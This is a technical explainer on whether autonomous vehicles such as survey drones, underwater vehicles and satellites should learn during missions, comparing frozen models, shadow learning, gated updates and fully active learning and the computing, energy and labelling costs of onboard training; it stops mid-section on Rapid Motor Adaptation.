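# Learning in deployed autonomous systems with limited computing power: frozen models, learning without effect, and learning that changes behaviour

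## What does it mean for an autonomous system to learn during a mission?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions for some period without a person directing each one. Examples include survey drones, satellites, underwater vehicles and field robots. Many of them carry a machine-learning model, which is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from a programmer's rules. They run it on a small computer, with limited energy and a slow or broken link to their operators. A mission is one period of operation, from release to recovery or to the next planned maintenance or update. A system learns during a mission when data gathered in that period change a model on board.

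Designers can prevent a system from learning during a mission, let it learn in the background without affecting its behaviour, or let what it learns change its behaviour immediately. The choice is awkward because people value these systems for their ability to respond to the unexpected, but that ability also makes their behaviour hard to vouch for. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, makes this point.

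### A survey vehicle over unfamiliar ground

Suppose an underwater vehicle photographs the seabed and sorts each picture into sand, mud or rock. Its classifier is a model, which ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), guidance from the body that writes Europe's space-engineering standards, defines as a function that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. Here the input is a picture and the output is three probabilities, one for each type of seabed. Engineers train the model by giving it many pictures, each with a label (the right answer, usually from a marine scientist), while an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs mostly match the labels. Running the trained model on a new picture is called inference, and it uses the parameters without changing them.

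Halfway through the survey, the vehicle crosses onto a bed of broken shell, a type of seafloor missing from its training set. Such encounters are common. In *Online Clustering of Seafloor Imagery for Interpretation during Long-Term AUV Operations*, Liang, Bodenmann and colleagues (2025) explain that cameras have to work one to ten metres above the bottom because water absorbs so much light, and each image covers a few metres of ground. Habitats and sediments extend over hundreds of metres, so a long survey is bound to meet new patterns.

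The classifier has no output for shell. Its three probabilities must add up to one, so it labels shell as sand or rock, possibly with high confidence. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks built on medical images, includes an example from a classifier of surgical instruments, which must choose a known label in the same way. Its average confidence was 79.07% when it labelled familiar images "grasper" and 94.04% when it gave the same label to images from an unfamiliar dataset.

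Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in operation. The shell bed is an extreme case, because the model has never had a class for it. More often, the classes are the same but look different. Doig, Pizarro and Williams (2023), in *Improved Benthic Classification using Resolution Scaling and SymmNet Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, trace the loss of accuracy between surveys to changes in camera, altitude, lighting and water. One of their two datasets combines images from a vehicle at an altitude of about six metres, where a pixel spans 6 mm of seabed, and another at two metres, where a pixel spans 0.8 mm. They rescaled the images to a common resolution and adapted the classifier with unlabelled images from the new survey, which raised accuracy by up to 28% over a classifier without either step. Because their method uses the same list of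 classes for both surveys, it could help a vehicle that meets darker sand than expected, but it could not add a class for shell.

It is hard to tell in advance how much a given shift will harm performance, and one that looks enormous to a person may be harmless. *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system* (2020) cites evidence that a change in seafloor texture markedly affects automatic target recognition in sonar, and adds that field data are too expensive to collect for every environment beforehand. By contrast, *BenthicDINO* (2026) describes a sonar model that learned only from natural seabed but outperformed models trained on labelled shipwreck images. The test used images of 28 shipwreck sites in Lake Huron, taken with a different sonar. Yet the same model confuses ripple fields with rock, even though it learned from natural seabed, because a small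 patch of the image can miss the repetition that marks a ripple field.

Labels are scarce during a mission because there is no marine scientist on board, and the right label can be hard to determine even ashore. *Seafloor Classification based on an AUV Based Sub-bottom Acoustic Probe Data* (2023) reports on a survey of manganese crust that was sometimes covered by a few millimetres of sediment. In those places, photographs indicate sediment, while acoustic echoes can indicate crust. Some of the training labels may have been wrong, and only physical sampling could identify the rock underneath. A vehicle that learns during a mission must get corrections from its own guesses, a second sensor, the results of its actions, or a person communicating with it remotely. Otherwise, it must learn without labels, which produces groups that have no names.

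### Two questions and the strategies they separate

Do any parameters change during the mission, and do those changes affect the system's behaviour? The acting model is the one whose outputs currently influence what the system does. Its output is f(x; p), where x is the input and p is the model's parameters. The value of p at release is p₀, and q is a second copy of the parameters.

| Strategy | What changes during the mission | Does it reach behaviour? | Output at time t |
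|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing | No | f(xₜ; p₀) |
| Shadow learning | The copy q | No | f(xₜ; p₀) |
| Gated update | The copy q, then p | After approval | f(xₜ; p₀), later f(xₜ; q) with the approved q |
| Fully active learning | p itself | Yes | f(xₜ; pₜ) |

A vehicle with a frozen model produces the same output for the same picture of shell in the first hour of a mission and the twentieth. The model still counts as frozen if engineers load new parameters between missions.

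In shadow learning, the copy q starts at p₀ and changes after each batch of data. A typical rule is q ← q − η∇L(q), where L measures the copy's error on the batch, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. Throughout the mission, p₀ produces every output the vehicle acts on. The vehicle returns with a survey that p₀ steered and a candidate model for the next survey. The copy shares a processor and a battery with the acting model, so if training slows inference or shortens the dive, the learning has affected behaviour and no longer meets the definition of shadow learning.

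Fully active learning applies the same kind of rule to p. (The term is unrelated to "active learning" in the sense of choosing which data to label.) Updating p creates a feedback loop. For example, if the vehicle turns towards ground that it classifies as rock, the parameters influence the route, the route determines which pictures come next, and those pictures change the parameters. Shadow learning has no such loop because q doesn't affect where the camera points.

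A gated update lies between shadow learning, where q never replaces p, and fully active learning, where it always does. The vehicle trains q, but q replaces p only after people or a fixed test approve. Suppose the vehicle carries a few hundred labelled photographs and accepts q only if it does at least as well as p on every class. Engineers put that set together before the mission, so it contains no shell. The test can catch a q that has become worse at recognising mud, but it cannot confirm that q is right about shell, so a person has to check that.

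The three-way division comes from Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture*, a NATO research group's design for software that defends the computers of a military vehicle, vessel or drone. They expected computing power on board to be limited and described three ways to deploy the learning function. In the first, the agent relies on databases loaded beforehand. In the second, it learns in order to report on the malware it encounters, but this learning does not affect its behaviour. In the third, everything can change during the mission, including the agent's goals. This third case is broader than the formula above, in which the parameters change but the measure of error stays fixed.

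Most sources divide learning in autonomous systems into two kinds. ECSS separates offline learning, in which the model is frozen at the end of development, from online learning, in which data from operation can update its parameters. *Sufficiency of the learning process*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, also has developers choose between offline and online learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines "continuous learning" as incremental training during the operation phase, and regulators use their own terms. No known standard divides systems into frozen models, learning without effect, and learning that changes behaviour, so these three categories are a working classification. They are useful because a two-way split has no separate place for shadow learning, in which a copy of the model learns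 without affecting the vehicle's behaviour. Read literally, ECSS's definition groups a vehicle with shadow learning with one whose steering changes as it learns, although the first behaves exactly as a frozen system would.

### Where estimation ends and learning begins

Many things change inside a vehicle during a mission in ways that nobody calls learning. A navigation filter revises its position estimate with each new reading. A mapping program adds an obstacle to its chart. A controller switches to the strong-current settings that engineers stored before launch. In each case, new data update a description of the present situation or select among stored options, but the rule that turns inputs into outputs stays the same. This is also true of a frozen network with an internal memory.

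A system can visibly adapt its behaviour without learning. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (2024) describes software for mine-hunting vehicles that changes the vehicle's route without changing its sonar recogniser. The software maps the areas where the recogniser is likely to do poorly, applies a threshold that the operator chose, and sends the vehicle back over the weak areas at the end of the (simulated) mission.

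The line between estimation and learning is disputed because the same mathematics can serve both. A filter that estimates position can use the same equations to estimate the vehicle's drag, which is a parameter of the model that predicts the vehicle's motion. Whether engineers call this estimation or learning is largely a matter of custom. Stored experience is also hard to classify. One design that Kott and colleagues sketch keeps a library of past episodes, each a sequence of actions with a score for the outcome. In their example, the agent's last two actions match the opening of an episode that scored 0.83, above the required 0.75, so the agent carries out the rest of that episode. They class this as learning, although no network weights change and only the stored episodes alter how the agent acts later.

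The seafloor system of Liang and colleagues is another border case. Its pretrained encoder, which reduces each photograph to 16 numbers, never changes, but the clusters of similar photographs form, merge and split as new batches arrive. The system keeps only a few thousand representative samples, so the amount of computation does not grow with the length of the survey. A shell bed could become its own cluster, but the cluster would have no name. On three recorded datasets, the method reached an average F1 score of 0.68, the highest of the online methods compared (F1 balances false alarms against misses, and 1 is perfect).

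One workable convention is that a system learns during a mission if mission data change stored values that were set by training or fitting before release. Position fixes then don't count as learning, but changes to the clusters do, because the clusters start from earlier data. Not everyone will accept this convention, though it may matter less for safety than the dispute suggests. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) holds that the role of learning in a system matters, rather than whether the system uses it. The clusters are shadow learning if they are used only in a summary for the scientists ashore, and fully active learning if they are used to choose the route.

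### Predictability, adaptability and assurance

A system is predictable if people can foresee its behaviour and reproduce it afterwards. With a frozen model, engineers need the picture and p₀ to work out why the vehicle called shell "rock". The hardware also matters because, as Dstl notes, operational computers may store numbers less precisely than the machines used for training. With fully active learning, engineers also need the update rule and every batch of data, in order, up to that moment. Forecasting is harder still because the data that will shape the model do not yet exist. A predictable system can still be wrong, since a frozen classifier that mislabels shell as rock will repeat the error on every pass.

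Adaptability is the capacity to regain performance after a change. For the survey vehicle, this means measuring how far accuracy falls at the edge of the shell bed, how much of it returns, how soon, and how many labels the recovery takes. Accuracy on the old ground should also be measured, since a model that favours recent data can quickly get worse on earlier data. Within one mission, neither a frozen model nor shadow learning recovers any of the lost accuracy, because shadow learning helps only once somebody installs q. The length of the mission therefore matters a great deal. A vehicle that surfaces every evening can have a new model every morning without ever learning actively, but a probe years from its next planned update cannot.

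Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system will behave acceptably. Each strategy can be judged by whether evidence gathered before the mission still applies during it. Dstl advises re-testing after every change to data, algorithm or hardware, but fully active learning changes the algorithm continually. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) warns that online learning can invalidate an assurance case that reviewers had already accepted. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, by Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, raises the same worry about retraining after deployment. The worry also applies to gated updates, because retraining produces a new model that the old safety case did not describe.

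Evidence from before the mission may not apply even if the model is frozen, because it also assumes that the world resembles the one in the tests. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a distribution shift does not necessarily make operation unsafe, but may still invalidate the calibration behind a safety threshold. Suppose the survey vehicle asks for help whenever its confidence drops below 60%, a threshold that engineers chose using pictures of sand, mud and rock. They have no evidence that this threshold works over shell, even though the model's parameters have not changed.

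One objection to learning systems is that they offer nothing stable to test. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) accepts that this is a real difficulty and proposes testing in stages, refining the description of the system and its permitted contexts as results come in. Karen Haigh, lecturing on electronic-warfare systems that must learn from a single observation and cannot wait for human supervision, goes further and argues that engineers should validate the learning process instead of the learned model. This is much harder than testing a frozen classifier, which has only one set of parameters, because the tests have to support a claim about every set of parameters the process might reach from data that nobody has yet collected.

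## How much learning can an onboard computer afford?

A vehicle with a frozen model only has to run inference. Shadow learning, gated updates and fully active learning all add onboard training, which takes more arithmetic and much more memory. *Training on the Fly* (Cereda, Giusti and Palossi, 2024) gives figures for a palm-sized drone that stays in front of a walking person. The drone's network has 304,000 parameters and estimates the person's position from each camera image. Processing one image takes 14.3 million multiply-and-add operations, while learning from one takes 53.1 million, or 3.7 times as many.

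### Why training costs more than inference

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes an input X, multiplies it by its weights W and adds its biases b. The result, Y = WX + b, passes through a simple non-linear step and becomes the input to the next layer. During inference, the computer can discard X as soon as it has computed Y, so it needs working memory for only a layer or two at a time.

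Training begins with the same forward pass, except that the computer keeps each X for later. Engineers call these stored values activations. The computer then compares the final output with the label to get the error, L, and works backwards from the last layer to the first. At each layer it starts with dY, the rate at which L changes with that layer's output, and calculates two products:

- dX = Wᵀ dY, which the layer before needs for its own calculation.
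- dW = dY Xᵀ, the gradient, which shows how L changes with each weight.

On the drone, the forward pass takes 14.3 million operations, the dX products 24.5 million and the dW products 14.3 million. An optimiser then turns the gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest optimiser moves each weight a small step against its gradient, like the update rule for q in the previous section. AdamW, a common alternative, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, which are used to set its step size.

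Training needs more memory than inference. Suppose a network has 2.5 million parameters, each stored in 4 bytes. The weights take up 10 MB, which is most of what inference needs. Training adds 10 MB for gradients and 20 MB for AdamW's averages, bringing the total to 40 MB before any activations. Plain gradient descent doesn't keep those averages, so it would reduce the total to 20 MB. Cereda and colleagues switched to it from Adam, a close relative of AdamW, because it needed a third of the computing. They got comparable accuracy after adjusting the step size.

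The memory needed for activations depends on image size and network shape, so it can't be estimated well from the parameter count. On the drone, one image produces 870 KB of activations, compared with 1.19 MB of weight gradients. Training on a batch of 32 images at once would multiply the activation memory by 32, so the drone's software processes the images one at a time and adds up their gradients.

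If only the final layer trains, and it turns 1,024 inputs into one output, it has 1,025 parameters, including the bias. Each parameter takes 16 bytes for its weight, gradient and AdamW averages, or about 16 KB in total. The rest of the network still occupies its 10 MB, but the computer only reads those weights and doesn't calculate gradients for them.

Learning also takes many steps. Training every layer for five passes over 512 images would require about 136 billion operations, as many as roughly 9,500 inferences. At its usual 48 images a second, the drone needs more than three minutes to run that many inferences, and it can fly for seven minutes at most.

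### Training less of the model

In the equations above, the gradient for a bias is dY, so a computer that trains only biases doesn't have to store the activations. TinyTL, a 2020 method for image classification, uses this, and Cereda and colleagues put its memory saving at up to 6.5 times. It reduces the arithmetic much less because the error still has to travel back through the layers.

Training only the final layer saves both. The computer doesn't have to pass the error back through the earlier layers. Those layers are frozen and always give the same result for a given image, so the computer can run them once per image and reuse the result on each pass. Cereda and colleagues tried these options on 4,700 recorded images of three people. Without any training on the new images, the model's error, which combines distances in metres with angles in radians, was 0.61.

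| What trains | Parameters | Memory per image | Operations per image and step | Error with true labels | Error with labels the drone could gather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 304,400 | 2,074 KB | 53.1 million | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Biases only | 500 | 17.7 KB | 38.7 million | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Final layer only | 7,700 | 31.9 KB | 0.02 million | 0.45 | 0.47 |

A sparse update trains a chosen subset of the parameters. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory*, measured how much training each layer's weights or biases improved accuracy, then searched for the combination with the largest total gain that fitted in memory. For a 43-layer network with 100 KB to spare, the resulting update froze the first 20 layers and trained the biases of the last 22 layers and some or all of the weights in six. This pattern makes sense because early layers have large activations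 and late layers have many weights, so the middle layers need the least memory to train.

They also trained with 8-bit integers, a form of quantisation. *On-device Training* (2022), an overview of such systems, describes quantisation as using a scaling factor s to map ordinary numbers onto a small range of integers, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. During training, storing W as W/s with a small s makes the weights larger and their gradients smaller, so the ratio of weights to gradients becomes too large by a factor of 1/s². Average accuracy across eight image datasets fell from 73.3% at full precision to 64.9%. Multiplying each gradient by 1/s² brought it back to 73.5% without using more memory.

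These methods, combined with software that discards each gradient right after using it, cut the memory for training a small image network from 303 MB to 141 KB. This made training possible on a microcontroller, a single-chip computer like those in household appliances. Lin and colleagues measured memory on the chip itself but simulated most of the accuracy tests on larger machines.

They also found that training only the final layer gave poor accuracy. On the drone, training every layer likewise cut the error much more than training only the final layer when the labels were perfect. With labels a drone could gather itself, that advantage nearly disappeared. In test flights with those labels, the final-layer version had the smallest position error, at 0.78 m compared with 1.03 m for the version that trained every layer. Each version made only three flights, so the order could easily change.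 Still, training every layer takes thousands of times more arithmetic, which is hard to justify for such a small gain.

Designers of working systems seem to have reached a similar view. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on learning in microcontrollers and similar chips. The most common design is a frozen, pretrained network with a small trainable part on top. Reducing the computing resources needed for the backward pass is the largest topic in the research on methods, but none of the surveyed works with a real application uses sparse or bias-only updates.

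Hardware narrows the choice further. The survey's smallest processors have between 8 and 264 KB of memory, and most lack circuits for floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractional numbers). Systems on these chips almost always adapt once, after installation, and often use a simple method such as averaging the features of each class. Ordinary microcontrollers, with roughly 60 to 512 KB, can run a backward pass if engineers reduce its memory use. Most systems that keep learning while retaining what they already know use chips with several small cores and more memory, because they have to store past examples.

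Pavan and colleagues find that stored training data often take more memory than anything else, although many papers leave them out of the total. On the drone, 512 images fill 7.8 MB of an 8 MB memory, which leaves too little room to train every layer. If the drone trains only the final layer, it can store that layer's inputs instead of the images, and the same dataset fits in about 1 MB.

The survey excludes larger processors such as the Raspberry Pi, so it is a poor guide to bigger drones and satellites. Many of these carry Nvidia Jetson computers, which have graphics processors and enough memory to spare 40 MB easily. Power and heat are more likely to limit learning on these computers.

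### Energy, heat and processor time

The energy used for training varies widely. Training the drone's final layer used 19.5 millijoules on a recent chip, the GAP9, and 665 millijoules on the older GAP8, which has no floating-point circuits. Cereda and colleagues measured these figures separately from the test flights. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) reports that a larger microcontroller drew 0.50 to 0.59 W while training and 0.33 to 0.40 W when idle. A nine-minute run on 90 images used about 0.07 watt-hours, or 250 joules. For Jetson computers, *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices* (2025) reports a power draw of 5 W for a very small network on the Nano model and 31 W for a larger one on the AGX.

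Long training runs can empty a battery. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), training a small add-on to a language model drew 4.0 to 4.2 W above the phone's idle level. One run began with a full charge, but the phone shut down at step 1,640 of 2,961, after the run had used 51.6 kilojoules. A vehicle at sea or in the air could also run out of power unless its software stops training while there is still enough charge to get home.

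Processor speed also affects how much energy learning uses. A faster clock draws more power but finishes the job sooner, so the most energy-efficient speed lies between the extremes and depends on the model. *Energy-Efficient GPU DVFS for Fine-Tuning of SLMs on Resource-constrained Embedded Devices* (2026) tested 11 clock speeds on a Jetson and found that the manufacturer's preset power modes could waste up to 25% of the energy.

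Brief spikes in current can shut down an onboard computer even when its average power use is acceptable. Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Orbit*, trained an image model on a Jetson aboard a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units. During ground tests, the computer lost power about 30 seconds into training. The team had already tested the power system with continuous matrix multiplication, which used more power on average than training did. But training caused current spikes that pulled the supply voltage below the 12 V the computer needed. Switching the Jetson from its 20 W mode to its 15 W mode fixed the problem.

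Heat was less of a problem. Training in orbit lasted about 13 minutes and warmed the graphics processor by 1 to 4 °C. The satellite was in the Earth's shadow at the time, and its builders had connected the computer to the outer wall so that heat could escape. This suggests that short sessions in the cold are unlikely to cause overheating, but it is weak evidence that a computer could train for hours in a sealed hull or in a drone in the sun.

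Training also takes processor time from the software that operates the vehicle. At 48 images a second, the small drone must process an image every 21 milliseconds. Final-layer training takes 6.6 seconds on the GAP8 at full speed, so the drone would miss more than 300 images if training used the whole chip. Cereda and colleagues suggest that a drone could land to train. *On-device Self-supervised Learning of Visual Perception Tasks aboard Hardware-limited Nano-quadrotors* (2024) instead sets aside the first part of the mission for training, and reports 22 seconds of training on the GAP9 for an earlier version of the method. Lupu and colleagues reserved two processor cores for commands so that a busy experiment couldn't block them.

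A less obvious drawback of onboard learning is that it uses computing power that could run a better frozen model. *Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023) compares the largest and smallest versions of the object detector YOLOv7. The largest scores about 57% on a standard measure of precision but is too demanding for a small drone. The smallest needs 60 times fewer calculations and scores 38.7%. A designer who has to shrink the acting model to make room for training should therefore check that learning will recover more accuracy than the shrinking loses.

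In space, radiation restricts the choice of computer. The main computer of NASA's Perseverance rover has a redesigned 1990s processor running at 200 MHz and 256 MB of memory. Miller and Lohn put the price of such radiation-hardened chips at nearly $200,000. The 40 MB example would fit in the rover's memory, but training would be slow and would share that memory with everything else on the rover.

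Commercial parts are faster but riskier. After tests in a proton beam, Lupu and colleagues expected their satellite's storage drive to need a restart about once every two years, with a 10% chance of permanent failure over the same period. Two full checks during the first year in orbit found no corrupted files, although the drive had been switched on for only about 45 hours in total. The team did not test whether the graphics processor was calculating correctly. Calculation errors matter more during training than during inference, because the effects of a brief fault can remain in the saved weights instead of spoiling a single output.

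### When shadow learning costs more than acting on the results

Shadow learning can need more memory than fully active learning. In the 2.5-million-parameter example, fully active learning changes the acting weights in place and needs 40 MB, not counting activations. Shadow learning needs 40 MB for the copy q and another 10 MB for the acting weights, p₀.

A second model also adds arithmetic. Pavan and colleagues calculate a system's total running time by adding up the time for each component, assuming that they run one after another, so a second model adds its full running time. With the small drone's network, a fully active system that learned from each image on arrival could use the same forward pass to act and to learn, for a total of 53.1 million operations. A shadow system would need that many to train q and another 14.3 million to run p₀, or 27% more. Running q on fresh images to check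 whether it has overtaken p₀ would take more operations still.

Several things can shrink or close the gap. If only the final layer trains, the two models can share the frozen layers, and the duplicate final layer takes about 4 KB. A careful designer of a fully active system would keep p₀ anyway, in case the vehicle has to revert to it. Some systems need two sets of weights for other reasons. The drone acts with 8-bit weights and trains with 32-bit ones, and the microcontroller that Lin and colleagues used keeps its original weights in read-only storage. The saving in arithmetic also disappears if the label arrives later than the image, because the fully active system then has to repeat the forward pass.

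Shadow learning is easier to schedule than fully active learning because its results aren't needed until the next mission. Training can wait until the vehicle is drifting, parked or charging. Fully active learning has to finish while the new conditions still last, which may be when the processor is busiest.

### Where the labels come from

The small drone now needs more time to collect images than to train on them. The GAP9 can train the final layer in half a second, but collecting 512 images at the recorded dataset's rate of four a second takes 128 seconds, nearly a third of the longest possible flight. The images also need labels. Pavan and colleagues conclude that a shortage of labels often keeps new methods out of real deployments, because most researchers who develop methods assume that labels are plentiful.

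A later sensor reading can serve as a label. Suppose the drone moves half a metre to the left while the person stands still. Its estimates of the person's relative position before and after the move should differ by half a metre, and training can penalise any mismatch. This needs no outside measurement of where the person is, since the drone tracks its own movement. In tests where the person's movements were known exactly, this method achieved 93% of the improvement from true labels when the drone's movement was tracked perfectly, and 85% when the tracking had realistic errors.

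It failed when the person's movements were unknown, because the software assumed that the person was standing still, and the model ended up giving the same answer for every image. Cereda and colleagues solved this by asking the person to stand at a known spot, such as one metre in front of the camera, while the drone moves around. With known positions for only 32 of the 512 images, training all layers reduced the error from 0.61 to 0.43, about half of the improvement possible with true labels. A second sensor can supply labels continuously and with little effort, but only if its measurements are reliably related to what the model predicts.

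People can provide labels for almost anything they can recognise, though slowly and in small numbers. Some systems in Pavan and colleagues' survey learn a new spoken keyword or a speaker's voice from one to five examples per class. The CubeSat team labelled 40 thermal images of the Moon on the ground and sent up the labels, which took 172 KB compared with 6.5 MB for a full set of weights. But people who already have the images and labels could also train the model on the ground, so the main reason to train on board is then the smaller upload. Lupu and colleagues acknowledge that ground labels are impractical for many space missions and would prefer systems that adapt without them.

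The model's own predictions are the source of labels that takes the fewest resources. The usual method treats an output as a correct label if its confidence exceeds a threshold, then trains on it. Each label requires one inference and neither a person nor a second sensor. This can work when the model is mostly right and conditions change gradually, such as when a seabed classifier is used over slightly darker sand than before. Over the shell bed, the classifier would confidently label shell as rock, and training on those labels would reinforce the error, which can compound.

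Some tasks don't require anyone to label the data. A monitor for a machine such as a fan can learn the machine's normal vibration and report anything different. The same approach suits a vehicle that only has to detect that the seabed has changed.

Testing also requires labels, and an image used for training can't give a fair test. The CubeSat team kept eight of their 40 images for testing. That may be enough for a demonstration with the Moon, but it would be weak evidence for approving a gated update on a vehicle that has to avoid obstacles.

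## When is a frozen model enough, and how does it fail?

A frozen model avoids the demands of onboard training because engineers train it fully beforehand, often on computers far too large for the vehicle to carry. But they must foresee the conditions the vehicle will meet, or prepare a model that can cope with some they didn't foresee.

### From training to a file on the vehicle

AlphaTruck is an off-road research truck, one-fifth the size of a full vehicle, that drives itself at 6 to 10 m/s. Rana, Thorpe and colleagues (2026, *AlphaTruck*) train its models on data-centre graphics processors, which can also run many simulations at once. They then test each model in the complete navigation software on a simulated truck, because an accurate model may still be too slow when it shares the processor with mapping and steering. Finally, they load the software onto a single Jetson computer in the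 truck. The same navigation code runs in the simulator and on the vehicle, but the team still tests outdoors because tyre grip on dirt and roots depends on quantities that are hard to measure.

Some experiments with real drones run the model on the ground instead of on the drone. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026), a model trained only in simulation succeeded on 84% of 25 real flights. It ran on a desktop graphics card, and its commands were sent to the drone by radio, so the result doesn't show that the model could run on board.

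Models usually need compression to fit on the device. Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, tested small language models that could choose a drone's next action, such as continuing a search or returning to base, while a separate computer kept the drone stable. Their test, UAVBench, has 2,000 written questions with seven possible actions each. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered LFM2 2.6B's score by only 1.25 percentage points, but it lowered SmolLM2 1.7B's score from 36.45% to 16.45%, close to the 14.29% expected from guessing. A model's accuracy before compression is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

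Compression can also break a model in ways that are easy to miss, because a broken run can still return something that looks like an answer. The team's first 4-bit version of Gemma 3n produced invalid numbers. When they compressed the model again from weights in a different 16-bit format, it scored 70.20%, the best result of any text-writing model they tried.

Engineers then convert the model into a format that the vehicle's computer can run. Michelson and colleagues tried to move four more models, which give a probability for each action instead of writing text, to a Qualcomm RB3 robotics board. Three never answered a question there:

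- The board's software couldn't compile the first.
- The conversion tool didn't support an operation in the second.
- The third had slightly different probabilities after conversion, beyond a limit the team had set in advance.

The fourth, H2O Lightning, ran partly on the main processor because one part of the model needed 497 MiB of graphics memory in a single block, and the board allowed no more than 256 MiB. Nobody could have predicted these problems from the models' sizes or benchmark scores.

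The last steps are to record the model's version and load it. To make H2O Lightning load, the team deleted an unused entry from its file, then checked that the weights were byte-for-byte unchanged. A useful version record includes such edits, the conversion tool, the runtime software and the type of computer. AlphaTruck's engineers package the truck's software and libraries together, which helps them run the same system on two types of Jetson computer.

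### Does frozen mean predictable?

Freezing a model gives engineers one fixed version to test, and they can replay a failure on the ground to check whether a repair removes it. They can also load the same file into every vehicle in a fleet, so one set of tests covers them all, but every vehicle then has the same undiscovered faults.

These benefits depend on the copies running on the same kind of computer with the same software. Michelson and colleagues compared how identical model files handled the same questions on the RB3 board and an Apple Mac.

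| Model | Correct on Mac | Correct on board | Same answer on both | Typical time on Mac | Typical time on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.10% | 41.05% | 1,943 of 1,999 | 0.31 s | 3.98 s |
| LFM2 2.6B | 69.30% | 68.30% | 1,775 of 1,999 | 0.53 s | 6.34 s |
| H2O Lightning 4B (100 questions only) | 80% | 80% | 97 of 100 | 0.97 s | 16.76 s |

The scores barely changed between the Mac and the board, but LFM2 gave different answers to 224 questions, about one in nine. On 79 the Mac was right and the board was wrong, and on 59 the reverse was true. On the other 86, both gave different wrong answers. Because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, a team that compared only overall scores would have missed most of the changes.

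For each of the first two models, the team repeated 20 of the changed questions three times on each machine. The same disagreements came back every time, so the changes weren't random. Rounding differences probably accumulated and changed the answers, although the team didn't trace them to a particular step, and the two machines also used different runtime software. The frozen models behaved consistently on each machine, but their behaviour on one didn't reliably predict their behaviour on the other. An engineer who replays a drone's mistake on a desktop computer might therefore fail to reproduce it.

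The board was also roughly 12 to 17 times slower. A drone that waits 17 seconds for a decision keeps following its old plan, so even a correct answer may come too late. The test used written descriptions instead of sensor data, and no drone flew, so it can't show how often the changed answers would affect a real flight.

Freezing a model fixes its calculations but not how long they take, which can vary on a single computer too. In hot weather, AlphaTruck's graphics processor slowed down enough to cause navigation failures, although the models hadn't changed. Even in normal conditions, each steering command responds to a position the truck has already left. At 10 m/s, the truck travels a metre during a delay of a tenth of a second. Rana and colleagues found that the truck followed a circular path much better when the controller allowed for the delay.

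### Preparing a fixed network for change

Engineers can prepare a frozen network for conditions they can't measure in advance. They train it in simulation and randomly vary the simulated vehicle, so that the network has to learn behaviour that works across all the variations. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used this method for a network that turns the satellite InnoCube to face a chosen direction. InnoCube weighs 4.2 kg and reached orbit in January 2025.

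The LeLaR team trained its network in a simulator with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's parameters to increase the numerical reward its actions earn. The network receives 39 numbers, including the pointing error and the satellite's rotation, and sets the torque of three reaction wheels once a second. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. During training, the team varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% on each axis and added sensor noise. The trained network takes up about 105 kB, and each calculation takes 38 milliseconds on a 40 MHz microcontroller, well within the one-second cycle.

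In the first test, on 30 October 2025, the satellite came within 1° of its target on every axis after 114 seconds. The team describes this as the first successful test of an AI attitude controller in orbit. The University of Würzburg's press release, *World Premiere in Space* (2025), mentions "self-learning" space systems, but this network was trained only on the ground and stayed frozen in orbit.

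The real wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, or stopped responding at low speed. The simulation had left out both behaviours. The network still reached the 1° target in every manoeuvre that the team reported, but the time it needed was much less predictable. When the satellite made the same turn six times in a row on 17 December, each turn took between 44 and 96 seconds, compared with 36 to 38 seconds in simulation.

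InnoCube's ordinary controller reached the 1° target in only three of seven similar manoeuvres. The comparison is unfair to that controller, because the original mission never needed such precision and nobody had tuned the controller for it. The results also depend on the satellite's own gyroscope, with no independent measurement of where the satellite was pointing, and no experiment lasted more than 15 minutes. A separate monitor would have switched the network off if it had exceeded set limits, but this never happened.

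Engineers can also prepare by storing several alternatives and choosing between them by a fixed rule. InnoCube can hold several networks, and its operators select one by radio command. A vehicle could also choose for itself. On AlphaTruck, a simple set of steering equations works as well as a learned model below about 4 m/s and takes less time to compute, while the learned model helps at higher speeds. A rule could switch between them at 4 m/s, with both still frozen. Engineers would have to test each option and the switch itself, since a truck travelling close to 4 m/s might keep switching back and forth. They would also need to know in advance which situations call for a separate option.

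### Networks that remember recent events

A frozen network can also adjust its behaviour by using a record of what has just happened. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method for walking robots, is an influential early example. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, began in simulation, where software knows the friction, load, motor strength and other conditions exactly. These make up a list of 17 numbers, e. One network, μ, reduces the list to eight numbers, z, and another, π, chooses the next joint positions, a, from the robot's current state, x:

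zₜ = μ(eₜ)

aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, zₜ)

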